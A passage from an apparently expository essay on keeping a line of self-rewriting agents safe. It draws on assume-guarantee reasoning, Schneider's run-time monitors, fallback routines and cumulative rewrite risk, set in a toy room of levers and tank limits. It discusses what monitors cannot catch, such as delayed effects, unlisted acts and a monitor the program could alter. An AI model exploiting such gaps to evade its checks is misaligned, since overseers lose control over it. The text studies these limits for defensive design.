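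This reasoning can look circular. Suppose both agents start by drawing 50 units, and each then sets its draw to whatever the other is drawing. A stays at or below 50 if B does, and B does if A does. Abadi and Lamport discuss a similar pair of processes. One repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, the other copies *c* into *d*, and both values start at 0. They consider two pairs of guarantees:

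- "*c* is always 0" and "*d* is always 0". Each process keeps its guarantee if the other does, and both guarantees hold.
- "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1". Again each process keeps its guarantee if the other does, but both values stay at 0 forever.

In the pair with "always", the first process to change its value would break its guarantee while its assumption about the other still held, which neither process can do. This argument does not work for "eventually", because a failure to reach 1, which Abadi and Lamport call a sin of omission, does not occur at any particular moment.

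To make the argument precise, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. If A has stayed within 50 units through step *n*, then B stays within 50 through step *n* + 1, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Both agents start within the limit, so by induction they stay within it at every step. The plain condition "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" is weaker, because it lets one agent exceed its limit first as long as the other exceeds its own later.

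Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* likewise finds the circular principle unsound in general, but sound for safety properties under some further conditions. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines circular rules that are also sound for liveness, and finds that several cannot prove every true statement about a combined system, typically missing ones about liveness.

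Timing can also spoil a combination. Suppose each agent draws 40 units and wants 20 more. Both see a total of 80 on the meter and prove that raising it to 100 is safe. If they act one after the other, the second agent sees 100 and stops, but if they act at the same moment, the total is 120. Abadi and Lamport meet a related difficulty when they join two queues into a longer one. For one common style of specification, they have to assume that the outputs of different components never change simultaneously.

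An agent that builds two successors to run side by side faces the same problem. It needs to divide the 100 units between them and show that each keeps to its share, because proving that each would be safe alone is not enough.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A prohibition can also survive from one successor to the next if a separate device enforces it on all of them. Schneider studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message.

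Such a monitor, like a gate that looks levers up in a table, does not depend on any successor's reasoning, so Löb's theorem raises no difficulty.

Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do next. The monitor can't allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the program might stop first. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken payment for a service. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

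Monitors cannot enforce every safety property either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is ten program steps instead, halting works because the program takes no further steps, although the person may then never get to use the printer.

Delayed gas creates a similar problem. If pulling lever 7 releases gas 4,000 steps later, halting the agent after the pull doesn't stop the machinery. A monitor that waits for signs of gas therefore acts too late. It has to block the pull itself, which requires someone to have traced the wire and found that lever 7 is dangerous. For levers that nobody has traced, the designer needs either a complete ban or a gate that checks proofs.

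The monitor must also detect every relevant act. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the policy must specify them all. He also requires the monitor to be isolated so that the program cannot alter it. These conditions correspond to the premises that the checks cover every effect and that the checker stays intact.

Later work gave monitors options besides halting the program. The monitors in *More Enforceable Security Policies* can also suppress an act and let the program continue, or insert acts of their own. Inserting acts matters when stopping is dangerous.

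### When doing nothing is forbidden

The argument about the first breach assumes that the room stays safe if the agents stop. Suppose instead that the tank holds 100 units of water, leaks one unit per step, and must never fall below 50. An agent that does nothing will eventually break this prohibition, so failing to find a proof, or thinking for too long, can now cause a breach.

The designer can replace "do nothing" with a simple routine that keeps the tank full enough. Fallenstein and Soares's design allows this because its fallback is a policy that chooses an action for each observation. Suppose the routine starts a pump that takes five steps to warm up and then adds three units per step. If the routine takes over when the tank holds 55 units, the level falls to 50 while the pump warms up and then rises by two units per step until the tank is full. If the routine takes over at 54, the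 level falls to 49 and the agent breaks the rule.

The room now counts as "secure" if there would be no breach if the routine took over at that moment and the agents did nothing else. Each agent must prove that its act leaves the room secure in this sense, and it must hand over to the routine before the level drops below 55. The four lines of the argument then work as before. The designer has to prove the routine correct once, and every later agent has to leave the pump in working order.

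Two prohibitions can leave no permitted action. If a second rule forbids running the pump while someone is repairing it, and the repair takes an hour, then both doing nothing and pumping break a rule. Proof checking cannot resolve this conflict. The agents would have to prevent it by filling the tank before anyone starts a repair, so the definition of "secure" has to include enough water to last through the repair.

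In rooms where doing nothing is permitted, an agent can obey all its prohibitions without achieving anything. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers favor avoidance goals, such as never going out of business, because these make sense over an unlimited future, with no arbitrary end date. But they say avoidance goals should complement positive goals, not replace them.

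### Small chances of error over many rewrites

So far every check has been correct. Now suppose that each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the checker, for instance through a copying error. A breach of this kind needs a first damaging rewrite, so the risk for the whole line is at most the sum of the risks at each rewrite. Over 100,000 rewrites,

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,

so the chance of any damage is at most 10 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, the designer would have to reduce the risk per rewrite to less than one in ten million.

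The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the actual chance of at least one failure is about 9.5 per cent. If they all have one common cause, so that either every rewrite fails or none does, the chance is only one in a million. At a million rewrites the bound reaches 100 per cent and gives no information. If rewrite 40,000 breaks the checker, the remaining 60,000 agents inherit the broken one.

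The total risk over many steps can stay small if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of an insurer that starts with 1 unit of capital and earns premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims average 0.2 each and arrive every 2 units of time on average. The insurer earns more than it pays out, so its reserves tend to grow and ruin becomes less likely over time. The chance that it is ever ruined is about 4 per cent. A line of agents would need a similar decline in risk. If the one-in-a-million chance halved with each rewrite, the total for an endless line would be at most two in a million, but if the chance stays the same and the errors are independent, damage eventually becomes almost certain.

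For an open-ended goal, adding up the errors gives no such bound. Each assurance in the chain about the button follows correctly from the next, so the chance of error at every step can be zero while the button is never pressed.
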